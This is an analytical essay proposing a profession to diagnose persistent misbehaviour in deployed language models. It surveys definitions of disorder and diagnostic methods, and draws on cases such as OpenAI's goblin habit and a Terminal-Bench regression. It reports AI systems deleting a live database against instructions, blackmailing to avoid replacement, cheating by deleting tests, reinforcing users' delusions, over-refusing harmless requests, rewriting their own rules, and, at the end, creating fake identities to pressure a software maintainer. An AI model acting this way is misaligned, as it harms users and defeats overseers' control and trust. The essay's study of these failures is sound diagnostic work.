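# Building a profession to diagnose behavioural disorders in deployed AI models

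## The work of diagnosing model behaviour and who does it today

Diagnosing model behaviour means finding out why an artificial intelligence (AI) model keeps behaving badly in the same way, and what would correct it. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their faults include flattering users, cheating on programming tests and deleting files without being asked. A behavioural pathology is a persistent, patterned and harmful way of behaving, though the medical word "pathology" is contentious.

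Staff at AI companies, government institutes and non-profit evaluators already investigate faults in model behaviour, but they have many job titles and no shared method. The proposed role of model-behaviour clinician would involve finding out what is wrong with a model's behaviour, why, and how to correct it.

### How a language model gets its behaviour

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple computing units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. A training program sets the weights automatically. It runs a very large number of examples through the network and adjusts the weights a little each time, so that the output moves closer to the example.

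Training begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next word of text, much of it from the internet. In *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey*, an interview with a team leader at Claude's maker Anthropic, Lindsey (2026) explains that this requires facts, grammar, mathematics and some planning. When a Claude model wrote a rhyming couplet, the units that represent "rabbit" became active at the end of the first line, long before the word appeared as the rhyme in the second.

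A pretrained network will continue any text. To make it converse, developers place the user's message in a dialogue between a human and an AI assistant, and the network writes the assistant's lines. Further training on sample dialogues and with reinforcement learning then determines the assistant's character. In reinforcement learning, people or automated scorers rate the model's answers, and the training program adjusts the weights to favour answers that rate well. Anthropic describes the character it is aiming for in a "constitution", and OpenAI does so in a "model spec".

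That character is the model's persona, and the same weights can produce others. If the script named Joan of Arc instead of the assistant, the network would write her lines, though not as well. The model can also drift out of the assistant persona mid-conversation, and Anthropic's *Assistant axis* mentions normally helpful models adopting "evil alter egos" or amplifying users' delusions. Other behaviour is just odd, and Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes a Claude that promised to deliver snacks to staff itself, dressed in a blazer and tie.

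A deployed model, one in real use, usually combines the model's weights with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the company running it that the model receives before the user's first message. Many deployed models also have tools that let them run commands, send emails or edit files over many steps; these models are called agents. Agents can do damage that a chatbot cannot. *Toward a public science of model behavior*, a July 2026 essay by the non-profit evaluator Transluce, describes how a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a start-up's live database in July 2025, during a freeze on changes and against repeated instructions. The main evidence in such a case is the transcript, the full record of what the model read, wrote and did in one run, including its written reasoning where available.

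### Why nobody can read the cause off the code

The cause of a language model's behaviour lies somewhere in its weights, an enormous list of unlabelled numbers. The program that runs the model does arithmetic with these numbers and contains no line about flattery or databases that a programmer could find and correct.

Researchers inside the companies, at least, have the access they need to study their models. Lindsey trained in computational neuroscience, where researchers can record only some of an animal's neurons, for a limited time, while the animal does what it likes. With a language model, they can record every unit at all times and repeat the task at will. Even so, Lindsey says, "we still don't really understand what's going on inside language models".

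For some concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or strategic manipulation, researchers can find groups of units inside a model whose activity correlates with the concept. They can then turn that activity up or down to see what changes. When Anthropic's researchers turned off a group associated with the concept of being in a test in an earlier Claude model, the model behaved worse. Its good behaviour in those tests had depended partly on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Reading the model's answers alone might not have revealed this.

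Sometimes the cause of a model's behaviour lies outside its weights. *Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) describes an agent on the OpenClaw platform that kept a file defining its own personality and rules. Over 30 days the file changed 14 times. The human operator made two of the changes and the agent made the other 12. In its edits, the agent deleted the phrase "eager to please" and gave itself the right to push back against instructions. Its weights never changed, so scanning them would have revealed nothing new.

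### What a model-behaviour clinician would do

A small and mostly harmless case illustrates the work. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins often in their answers. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and staff looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked them to include the word "goblin". Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, and that of "gremlin" by 52%, though nobody was much alarmed.

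Mentions of the creatures increased again with GPT-5.4, and this time the staff investigated the source. ChatGPT at the time let users choose among personalities, each with its own system prompt. The prompt for one of them, "Nerdy", instructed the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. If the model had picked up the habit from a trend on the internet, the mentions would have been spread more evenly across its responses.

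The investigators then examined training by comparing answers to the same task with and without creature words. The automated reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This did not explain why goblins also appeared for users who had never chosen Nerdy, so the investigators tracked the words over the course of training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. Their explanation is that the reward produced the habit in one setting, and it spread when answers containing it went back into the training data. This is plausible, but OpenAI reports no comparison model trained without the reward, so the evidence for the spread is limited to the similar increases and the many creature words found in later training data.

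OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause, so for that model the company added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex. The instruction suppresses mentions of goblins but doesn't remove the learned habit.

A clinician would do the same kind of work on behaviour that hurts people, starting from a complaint and the transcripts behind it. The clinician would then make a differential diagnosis by listing the possible causes (training, system prompt, persona, tools, memory, the user's own messages) and running tests to rule them out. One such test is a replay, which runs the recorded situation again with one thing changed. Finally, the clinician would propose a correction and check that it worked.

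Red-teamers, who provoke failures before others do, are one of several existing occupations that overlap with this work. Lindsey describes scenarios in which a model could sabotage the company it works for to avoid being shut down, and a well-known one in which older models, acting as an email assistant, blackmailed the man about to replace them. A successful provocation proves that a failure can happen, but it is little evidence of how often the failure happens in ordinary use. Lindsey thinks the testers in the blackmail case had "stacked the deck" by writing a story in which blackmail was the obvious next scene.

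Evaluators measure how often a model shows a particular behaviour. *Toward a public science of model behavior* describes how they build simulated situations, run models through them, and have a second AI system judge each transcript against a written definition of the behaviour. They can then compare the resulting rates between models and over time. A clinician can tell from a rate that there is a behaviour to explain, and whether a correction has reduced it.

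Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside the network. Anthropic's researchers looked at models that cheat on programming tasks, for instance by deleting a test they cannot pass. Activity in units that represent desperation rose with each failed attempt. When the researchers turned those units down, the model gave up and apologised instead of cheating, and when they turned them up, it cheated more. Because the researchers intervened, this is strong evidence about one part of the cause. A clinician would still want to know why the task was impossible and whether the instructions left the model any acceptable way to fail.

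A psychiatrist's patient is the person using the model. Psychiatric Times (August 2025) complained that chatbots which compulsively validate their users are bad at "reality testing" for vulnerable people, and that companies had kept mental health professionals out of the training of their bots. *Technological folie à deux*, by Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, takes its title from the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share, and discusses feedback loops between chatbots and mental health. The same conversation can therefore concern both a psychiatrist, who treats the person's delusion, and a model clinician, who would ask why the model kept agreeing with it.

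### Who does parts of the work now

Anthropic has the team whose name comes closest to the role. The company announced an "AI psychiatry" team on 24 July 2025, as part of its interpretability efforts, in a post carried in the trending-topics feed of OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Field reported soon afterwards, in *Anthropic studied what gives an AI system its 'personality'*, that Lindsey would lead the team. Field also warned that an AI system has no personality and that the researchers use such words for convenience. The team is now called "model psych". Lindsey says "psych" stands for "psychology or psychiatry or psychic" and that no one really knows which.

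*Jack Lindsey*, a profile of the team's leader on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes the work more exactly. The team studies the internal basis of models' introspection, personas, representations of emotion and awareness of their situation. It uses the results to audit Anthropic's production models, monitoring their internal activity for signs of deception, manipulation or awareness of being evaluated. In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, the researchers examined early versions that deleted files or posted private information without being asked. Activity representing positive emotion rose just before these actions, and when the researchers reduced this activity, the model was more likely to stop and reconsider.

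This is diagnostic work, but the team does it as research. Anthropic says its interpretability group aims to explain models' behaviour and find problems "that are hard to see from the outside". That description covers a good part of a clinician's job but omits taking complaints, keeping case records and following up. The profile gives Lindsey's title as Member of Technical Staff. OpenAI's goblin investigators started from user complaints, which is closer to how a patient reaches a doctor, and OpenAI says their investigation produced new tools for auditing behaviour.

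The United Kingdom's government has an AI Security Institute that tests models itself. To see whether models would sabotage AI safety research, the institute ran them in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, inside a real codebase to resemble actual use. Institute staff also co-wrote the paper by Dohnány and colleagues, which makes the institute one of the few places that study both chatbots and the people who talk to them.

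Transluce works from outside the companies and, according to its *Research* page, conducts "independent evaluations to better understand AI model behavior". It was using the medical vocabulary by June 2025, in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*. It also investigates incidents, including the activity of stray agents on the public internet in 2026. Two of its five entries on incidents carry the note "Model and operator unknown", which means the investigator can see the behaviour but cannot tell which model produced it. Laboratory teams do not have this difficulty with their own models. *Transluce fund scalable democratic oversight of AI*, a funding appeal on Manifund, says that developers have used Transluce's systems to align models such as Claude 4 and that governments have used them to assess risks to the public, so the organisation supplies tools to the industry as well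 as examining it from outside.

Transluce's own essay calls existing studies of model behaviour "fairly ad hoc". The description fits because each of these groups chooses its own cases and methods, though their findings are real and some are experimental.

### From robopsychology to Model Medicine

Isaac Asimov imagined specialists in machine misbehaviour before such machines existed. He coined the word "robopsychology" in the stories later collected as *I, Robot*. Their heroine, Susan Calvin, who first appeared in "Liar!" in 1941, is chief robopsychologist at a robot manufacturer and works out why robots act strangely, using both mathematical analysis and ordinary psychology. Scholars later used the word to mean the study of how living among robots affects people, but the older sense survived in places. In 2012 Andrea Kuszewski, a self-described robopsychologist, listed dealing with "maladaptive"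 machine behaviour among the duties of the job.

Jeong's *Model Medicine* (March 2026) is a plan for a whole discipline. Jeong, a physician at a South Korean institute of science and technology, compares interpretability to anatomy before clinical medicine existed. Andreas Vesalius published an accurate anatomy of the human body in 1543, but knowing where the liver is does not tell a doctor how to distinguish hepatitis from cirrhosis. William Osler's systematic teaching of diagnosis and treatment came more than three centuries later. Jeong thinks research on AI models is still at an early stage of a similar development. He proposes fifteen subdisciplines in four divisions, which include much research that already exists under other names.

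| Division | Subdisciplines | Examples of what belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Model Sciences | anatomy, physiology, genetics, biochemistry, developmental biology | interpretability research, studies of how training shapes a network |
| Clinical Model Sciences | semiology (the description of signs), nosology (classification), diagnostics, therapeutics, preventive medicine | red-teaming, benchmark tests, retraining, filtering of training data |
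| Model Public Health | epidemiology, ecology, human–AI coevolutionary medicine | tricks for evading safeguards that spread from one family of models to another |
| Model Architectural Medicine | layered core theory, phylogenetics | designs that keep basic abilities apart from later learning, weaknesses that related models share |

Jeong acknowledges that only part of this exists. Neural MRI, a program that scans a model's internals, works and is open to anyone. There are also experimental data from a simulated economy called Agora-12, in which four models running as 720 agents made 24,923 decisions. How well an agent survived depended on the combination of model and language condition, not just on either alone. The evidence for that interaction is modest (p = 0.039, meaning that if there were no interaction, chance would produce an effect at least this large about four times in a hundred).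 Trading games are also quite different from a chatbot advising a customer.

Much of the rest is still only designed or planned. Jeong has drafted a temperament test for models, but has not validated it at scale, set normal ranges, or tested whether different examiners would agree. Diagnostic criteria exist for five syndromes, and Jeong writes that their structure "ensures" two clinicians would reach the same diagnosis. Jeong has applied them in only one case report, which cannot show whether clinicians would agree. M-CARE, the standard format for case reports, has also been used only once. The treatment scheme is "entirely theoretical". Methods for examining a model's instructions and surroundings, tracing how these interact with its weights, and following the model over time are "conceptual". Diagnosing the agent that rewrote its own personality file, Jeong's opening example, would require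 these methods.

The discipline could also draw on fields other than medicine. In *The Case for Model Science* (May 2026), Biecek, Longo and colleagues similarly complain that researchers rank models on benchmarks and lose interest in each one when a stronger one appears, even while millions of people still use it. They propose shared catalogues of models, datasets and findings, along with deep study of individual models, and they draw on cognitive science, neuroscience and agriculture as well as medicine. From medicine they take the idea that understanding a mechanism, diagnosing a patient and treating one are separate skills, none of which can replace the others. They also note that medicine developed its own schools and careers for such work, but they leave curricula, certification and career paths for people who work on AI models to future work.

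## When unwanted model behaviour counts as a disorder

In medicine, calling a condition a disorder implies that something in the patient is not working as it should. Anyone who applies the word to a language model has to say what "should" means for a machine. OpenAI's models persistently mentioned goblins, and staff could trace the reason, but the habit was mostly harmless and few people would call it a disorder. Philosophers of medicine have argued since the 1970s about what counts as a disorder in people, and two definitions dominate the debate.

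### Two definitions of disorder in people

In *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (1977), the philosopher Christopher Boorse defined disease as a departure from normal biological function. What counts as normal depends on a reference class, a group of organisms with the same design, such as women of a certain age. The normal function of a body part is what it typically contributes to survival and reproduction in that group. The heart's function is to pump blood rather than to make a sound, because pumping is what keeps animals alive. A member of the group is healthy if every part is ready to perform its functions at least as well as is typical. A disease is a type of internal state that reduces some function below that level.

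This definition does not refer to suffering or to anyone's values. Boorse (2024) points out in *Wakefield’s Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory* that athlete's foot is a disease even in people who never notice it. Critics doubt that the definition is as free of values as it looks. Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, asked why doctors should compare people of the same age and sex rather than, for example, people of the same sexual orientation. *Health as a Secondary Property* extends the question to postcode, hair colour and make of car. The choice of group matters because a person can look healthy when compared only with others who have the same condition.

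Jerome Wakefield, a professor at New York University, counts a condition as a disorder only if it harms the person, by the standards of the person's culture, and results from the inability of some internal mechanism to perform its natural function. A natural function is an effect that helps to explain why the mechanism evolved. This notion of function depends on the past, as *Is infertility a disease and does it matter?* explains. Hearts, for example, exist today because pumping blood helped the ancestors of today's animals to reproduce. Wakefield contrasts reading disorder with illiteracy, an example that *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V* repeats. Someone with a reading disorder has a mechanism that fails, whereas an illiterate person may have a sound brain but no schooling.

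*Defining mental disorder. Exploring the 'natural function' approach* describes Wakefield's combination of fact and value as a bridge between people who regard mental disorder as a social construct and those who regard it as a biological fact. Boorse rejects the requirement that a disorder be harmful, and he and Wakefield still argue over what that requirement implies for American psychiatry's 1973 decision to stop classing homosexuality as a disorder. Other critics attack the evolutionary half of Wakefield's definition. One objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Disorder (Illness)* (2019) is that nobody has established what most mental mechanisms evolved to do. Some disorders may also come from a mismatch between a working mechanism and its surroundings.

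### Which premises carry over to a model

If Boorse's reference class is all copies of a model, a fault in the weights cannot count as a disease, because every copy has it and none falls below the typical level. Copies otherwise seem to make a good reference class, since they are more alike than the members of any species. If the class is a set of different models, the diagnosis depends on which models are included. In August 2026, Transluce found that GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions and mania in 69% to 82% of simulated conversations with users in crisis. Among those models, reinforcing delusions was normal. The newest models did it in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations. Measured against them, the older models would count as diseased, even though nothing inside them had changed.

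Survival and reproduction apply even less well to models. A model does not reproduce, and its closest equivalent to survival is continued use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) traces chatbots' people-pleasing to how companies train them, and argues that this behaviour fosters engagement and attachment. On a survival test, people-pleasing would therefore count as a healthy function.

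Boorse's more basic idea, that a function is a contribution to a goal, is easier to keep. Boorse concedes that an organism's highest goals are partly indeterminate and that biologists have to settle them according to their interests. With a product, somebody openly assigns the goal. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats a system's function as roughly what its designers intend it to do. Whether the model does this is still a question of fact, which outsiders can test. But choosing the goal is a value judgement, so a definition of this kind can't be value-free, as Boorse claimed his was.

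His distinction between a disease and a condition that makes disease more likely still holds. Appendicitis is a disease, but having an appendix is not. Similarly, a red-teamer who shows that a determined attacker can trick a model into giving dangerous advice has found a weakness, but not yet a disorder.

Wakefield's first requirement is harm to the one who has the condition. Whether a machine can be harmed is unsettled, and Schulz and Scheuber (2026) leave the question aside in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* They therefore treat an anxious-looking state in a language model as, at most, a model of a human process. When chatbots misbehave, they mainly hurt users. Psychiatry has a similar difficulty with antisocial personality disorder, which *Should Behavior Harmful to Others Be a Sufficient Criterion of Mental Disorders?* examines. Wakefield does not rely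 on social values alone because psychiatrists could then declare any unpopular behaviour an illness. That danger is serious for people but much less so for a commercial product. It therefore seems reasonable to count harm to users and bystanders, though this brings the concept closer to a safety defect in a car than to an illness.

The requirement of a failed natural function is harder to apply to models. Reinforcement learning resembles natural selection, since a trained habit exists because of its past effect on the ratings that the model's answers received. Taken literally, the habit's natural function is to earn a high score, so a model that flatters because raters liked flattery has not malfunctioned. But unlike evolution, training has a designer, whose wishes can differ from what the process selects, and the goblin habit arose from such a difference.

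*Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (2025) proposes to avoid the question of whether models have experiences by adapting a theory of mental disorder to AI and looking inside the model for the processes the theory describes. This method could show that a problem behaviour has a stable internal basis. It would miss faults that have no human counterpart, and somebody would still have to decide which internal processes a machine should not have.

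### A definition written for machines

In *Psychopathia Machinalis*, Watson and Hessami (2025) propose a definition written specifically for AI systems. They define a "synthetic pathology" as "a persistent and maladaptive pattern of deviation from normative or intended operation" that significantly impairs the system's function, reliability or alignment (its agreement with human goals and values) and goes beyond isolated errors and simple bugs. To enter their catalogue of 32 disorders, a dysfunction needs a plausible and distinct cause that is specific to AI. They call the comparison with mental illness an analogy, and say that machines do not suffer as far as anyone can currently tell.

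This definition rightly drops both evolution and harm to the bearer. It still needs a norm to deviate from, which Watson and Hessami call "normative machine coherence", meaning that a model reliably, predictably and robustly keeps to its intended parameters, goals and ethical constraints. They assume this baseline without saying who sets it. The phrase "normative or intended" combines two standards that conflict when a company intends something most people think is wrong. "Maladaptive" is also incomplete, since a behaviour can be adaptive only in relation to some end. They also don't say how persistent or severe a pattern has to be.

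Schulz and Scheuber are more exact about persistence. A model picks each word partly at random, so they compare repeated runs instead of single replies. They also check whether a state persists in a new conversation with nothing carried over. A lasting state does because it is in the weights, while an in-context state disappears with the text that caused it. Users may not notice the difference, because a product that loads the same bad system prompt into every conversation will reproduce the in-context state each time.

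As a baseline, Schulz and Scheuber use a copy of the model that did not go through the experience under study. Any difference between the two copies then comes from that experience. Doctors can never get such clean evidence about a person, because people can't be copied. The comparison shows that the model changed, but not which copy behaves as it should, and the baseline copy may have been the worse one.

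### Whose intention sets the baseline

The "intended operation" of a deployed model means something different to each of at least four parties: the developer that trained it, the operator that built a product on it, the user, and the public affected by it. For example, a shop may want its chatbot to push the most expensive washing machine, while the customer wants an honest comparison and the public wants shops not to deceive people.

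A published specification can rank these intentions. In the April version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), platform rules come first, and neither operators nor users can override them. Most are prohibitions, such as those against causing direct physical harm to people or breaking laws. Operators' instructions come next, and models should obey them unless a platform rule overrides them. OpenAI calls operators "developers" because they build on its interface. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI describes the Spec as its main way of publishing the important rules behind its models' behaviour. An outside clinician can therefore compare a transcript with a text that the company wrote before the case arose.

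*SpecEval* (2025) compares the behaviour of 16 models with the specifications of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using another AI model to judge each answer. It focused on how well the three companies' models follow their own developer's guidelines, and found "significant and consistent discrepancies". If departures from the guidelines are that common, a departure alone is not enough to count as a disorder.

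The main weakness of a specification as a baseline is that the company writes it. If its rules allowed flattery, a flattering model would be normal by definition. The rules also change. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it had reorganised the Spec around five values and retired much of the detailed style guidance, so a model that departed from the old baseline could meet the new one without any change to its weights.

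More than 30 clinical experts, from organisations such as the American Psychological Association and Crisis Text Line, helped Transluce define and validate the 14 behaviours that its mental-health evaluation measures. Half have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the rest are more exploratory. Relying on such experts gives a standard of harm that does not depend on the developer's wishes, but only in fields where the expertise exists.

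A usable definition of disorder needs a standard for abnormality and a standard for harm. A deployed model's behaviour would count as a disorder if it recurs when the situation recurs, departs from a baseline named and dated in the diagnosis, and harms someone or probably would. Someone other than the developer would have to help set the standard for harm.

### Cases that strain the definition

Some models delete a programming test that they cannot pass. If training rewarded a passed test however the model achieved it, the model is doing exactly what training selected. In Wakefield's terms no mechanism has failed, and the case resembles a bad education more than a reading disorder. It is still a failure by the standard of the developer's intention. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* distinguishes a system that does not fulfil its intended function from one that fulfils it through an unintended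 mechanism. A model that deletes the test and leaves the program broken does not fulfil its function. One that exploits the scoring but still delivers working code fulfils it through an unintended mechanism, and may do no harm until somebody relies on the method. Watson and Hessami treat reward gaming as a possible cause of a disorder, which seems right. The cheating is the disorder and the faulty reward is its cause, so the correction has to include changing the reward.

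A model that obeys a bad instruction is harder to judge. Suppose an operator's system prompt tells a chatbot never to contradict customers, and the chatbot agrees with a customer who has the dose of a medicine wrong. Under the Model Spec's ranking, the model should obey the operator unless a platform rule overrides the instruction. If no such rule applies, the model is working and the fault lies in the product. Replaying the conversation without the prompt would show this. If the rule against direct physical harm applies, the model should have refused, and a model that regularly obeys such prompts has a disorder. Two clinicians who agree on every fact in the transcript could still reach different diagnoses if they interpret the rule differently.

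A model may guess because of how its tests are scored. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess loses 0.6 points on average, and guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. A model that guesses after training under the first rule has learned what that rule rewards. Its developer probably wants both high scores and honest answers, so guessing is partly consistent with "intended operation" and partly contrary to it. Whether it counts as a disorder therefore has to depend on harm, and confident guesses about medicines are far more dangerous than confident guesses about trivia.

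An over-cautious model refuses harmless requests. Wakefield's notion of harm includes being deprived of a benefit, so a needless refusal can qualify, and Watson and Hessami's catalogue has an entry for moral vigilance so rigid that it cripples the system. It is hard to decide how much needless refusal should count as a disorder. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched an index on 1 December (*Toward a safer future*, 2026) that scores models both on refusing dangerous requests and on helping with innocent ones. Four of its five tests are existing public evaluations, and the firm built the fifth to check whether refusals hold up when users try common tricks to get around them. A combined score could be the same for a model that refuses too much and one that refuses too little, so a clinician would want to see the two error rates separately.

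The right balance also depends on the product. More needless refusals are acceptable in a homework helper for children than in a tool for security researchers. Boorse held that medicine has no notion of a condition being pathological for a particular person in a particular environment, only of it being bad for that person there. But a model's purpose changes from one product to the next, so it is hard to avoid the notion of a behaviour being pathological for a particular model in a particular product.

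Users can also disagree about whether a behaviour is bad. In tests through the ChatGPT app, Kirgis and colleagues found three times as much negative behaviour per turn from GPT-4o as from GPT-5, weighted by strength. They counted flattery, escalation, reinforcement of delusions and harmful advice. Yet they cite press reports of a backlash against GPT-5 for being colder. A useful test comes from the 1980 edition of the American psychiatric manual, whose definition of mental disorder, quoted in *What is in a name?*, excludes disturbances that exist only in the relationship between the individual and society. If some users just find a warm tone irritating, that is a conflict of taste with other users, and a choice of personalities would settle it. Reinforcing a delusion is different because it harms the person who has it, however many other people enjoy the same manner.

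Requests for fiction about suicide show how to describe such a fault more precisely. A novelist has good reason to want help with such a scene. Fried and Mills (2026) report in *AI safety gaps* that the Transluce evaluation found most models too willing to help with this writing, and with farewell notes, even when the user's distress was apparent. "Models aren't great at detecting that", Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told them. The disorder is the failure to respond to signs of distress, and banning the subject would replace it with over-caution.

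### What the patient is

A clinician diagnosing a model must decide whether the patient is the weights, the persona, the whole deployed product or a group of agents working together. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) argues that what counts as the same system depends on the kind of thing one chooses to identify, and that one can choose at any level of detail. The choice is therefore practical, and the clinician should base it on where a correction would work.

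If a behaviour survives a fresh start with no system prompt, it is in the weights, and every product built on them may have it too. A persona, however, can go wrong in one long conversation and recover in the next. *Are mental dysfunctions autonomous from brain dysfunctions?* discusses Wakefield's argument for a similar separation between mental and brain dysfunction, using a comparison to software and hardware in which a program can crash on a working computer. The comparison is imperfect for models, because the tendency to drift out of a persona is itself in the weights. In a group of agents, each member may behave well alone while the trouble lies in what they pass to one another. To find out, a clinician would have to run them separately and then together.

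The distinction between a model's weights and the product built on them matters most in everyday cases, because evaluators usually test the model while the public uses the product. Most tests go through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send text straight to a model. Consumers use an app, where the developer may add a system prompt, memory, filters or a router that passes sensitive conversations to a different model.

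Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 through the API and in the ChatGPT app. Another AI model, Kimi K2, played a user drifting into conspiracy theories, mania or pseudoscience for 20 turns, and research assistants graded every reply. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API as in the app, and in the app it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 behaved worse in the app, but the gap was smaller. OpenAI says it provides these API versions so that people can evaluate the models behind ChatGPT. The study had only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, and the two human graders agreed only moderately, but the difference for GPT-4o is large.

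A clinician who saw only the API results would have diagnosed severe reinforcement of delusions in GPT-4o and might have recommended retraining. The app results suggest that something outside the model was suppressing part of the problem. That protects ChatGPT's users but not the customers of other companies that build on the same API. With GPT-5, the clinician would look for something in the app that made the problem slightly worse.

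For its far larger August 2026 evaluation, Transluce ran more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 variants of models from eight developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce privileged access so that it could compare their APIs with their consumer apps. Transluce found that, apart from the banners that show users where to find help, the models were not generally safer in the apps. The apps' extra layers therefore do not seem to correct the faults of recent models, and fixing the remaining faults probably requires changes to training.

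The banners also show that a diagnosis can depend on whether the app or the model is being assessed. An app that displays a crisis line beside a farewell note has responded to the danger, but the model that wrote the note has not. Fried and Mills report that models now increasingly urge a user to seek support and supply the harmful material in the same reply. An evaluator who checks only whether help was offered would pass both the app and a model that replies this way.

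Even a named version of a model can change during an investigation. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5 with another project's August results from the same API version. The model showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive in August, but the ratio had roughly reversed by October, so a diagnosis without a date would be wrong for one of those months.

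By August 2026, developers offered GPT-4o and other models of its generation only through their APIs. Transluce links these models to cases of suicide and psychosis, but could not test them as most consumers had known them. Someone investigating an old complaint could still query the model, but not the product the user had talked to.

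## How investigators trace a behaviour to its cause

A behaviour can meet the definition of a disorder before anyone knows its cause. Laboratories and evaluators look for causes in broadly similar ways, and their 2026 investigations contain the outline of a diagnostic procedure.

### The steps of a diagnosis

An investigator first describes the behaviour precisely enough for someone else to recognise it in a transcript. Two people could more easily agree on whether a model kept attacking a computer after reading that it belonged to an outsider than on whether the model was reckless. The description also needs the model's version, the date, and the instructions and tools it was given, since any of these may matter.

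The next step is to reproduce the behaviour. Since a model's replies vary, the investigator has to repeat the situation and count how often the behaviour occurs. It is easy to draw the wrong conclusion from a small number of runs. If a behaviour occurs in 5% of runs, there is a 36% chance that it won't appear in 20 runs, so 20 clean runs after a correction are weak evidence that the correction worked.

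The investigator then lists the possible causes. The fault may lie in the model's weights, or the instructions may be ambiguous or leave out a prohibition. A tool may return false information. In a test, the environment may make the task impossible or leave open something the designers meant to close off. The apparent behaviour may also be a measurement error, for example if an automated grader misreads the transcripts. Several of these causes can act together.

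To separate possible causes, the investigator compares altered replays with unaltered ones. If the rate of the behaviour differs, the altered item contributes to it. If the rate stays the same, the item may still have mattered before the point where the replay begins. Developers can also look inside the network for evidence that doesn't appear in the text. Finally, the investigator states how confident they are in each part of the explanation, because they can establish what triggers a behaviour without learning how training produced it.

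| Evidence | What it can show | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The transcript, with the model's written reasoning | What the model read and did, in order, and the reasons it wrote down | Models do not write down everything that affects their actions, and the reasons they give may be false |
| Answers to follow-up questions | Whether the model can judge the situation correctly when someone asks | Answers change with the wording of the question and may have little effect on what the model does |
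| Replays with one thing changed | Whether that thing affects the behaviour from that point on | The earlier part of the transcript may already contain bad behaviour, which the model continues |
| New simulated scenarios | Whether the behaviour occurs in other situations and other models | The model may recognise the simulation |
| Measurements inside the network | Signs of concepts that the model's text leaves out | The tools that translate internal activity into words can invent things |
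| Comparisons of training runs | Whether a particular part of training can produce the behaviour | Usually only the developer has the data, and the original training may have differed |

Most of these limits come from Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four incidents. Its investigators trust the model's written reasoning and answers to questions the most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Experience is a weak reason to trust them, since both depend on the model describing itself accurately.

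### A coding score that fell

Terminal-Bench tests models on tasks on a computer's command line. On its official leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 36.9%, while the older GPT-5 Codex scored 43.4% with the same supporting software. When a newer model does worse, a fault in its weights is an obvious possible cause.

Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) describes a search for the cause of a performance regression that took less than an hour. Transluce first reproduced the problem by running the benchmark itself, and found a gap of 11.4 percentage points in the same direction as the original. An AI judge then compared each failed run by GPT-5 Codex or GPT-5.1 Codex with a successful run by the other model on the same task, and wrote a short explanation of the failure. GPT-5 Codex tended to make engineering mistakes, such as corrupting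 files as it wrote them, while GPT-5.1 Codex tended to run out of time waiting for long processes, such as large installations.

This suggested a hypothesis that Transluce could check by counting timeouts. GPT-5.1 Codex timed out in 49% of runs and GPT-5 Codex in 29%. The benchmark's system prompt does not mention a time limit.

Time-outs alone could produce a gap of about the observed size. Suppose that both models solve 60% of the tasks they finish in time and none of the others. In 100 runs, GPT-5 Codex finishes 71 and solves about 43, while GPT-5.1 Codex finishes 51 and solves about 31. The gap is 12 points, even though the two models are equally good at the tasks they finish.

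When Transluce kept only the tasks on which neither model timed out, the ranking reversed and GPT-5.1 Codex led by 7 points. This supports Transluce's view that the drop "probably" comes from time-outs, but the evidence doesn't justify much more confidence than that, because tasks that both models finish in time are not a random sample and may happen to suit the newer model. A stronger test would rerun everything with only the time limit changed, or with the limit stated in the prompt.

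The finding also changes the remedy. A sentence about the time limit might fix the problem, whereas retraining the model to write better code would not address it. Someone who really has a tight deadline would still have reason to prefer the older model.

### The AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving a test system. The institute was running a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Staff had left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the most the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, models had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 separate actions,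 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

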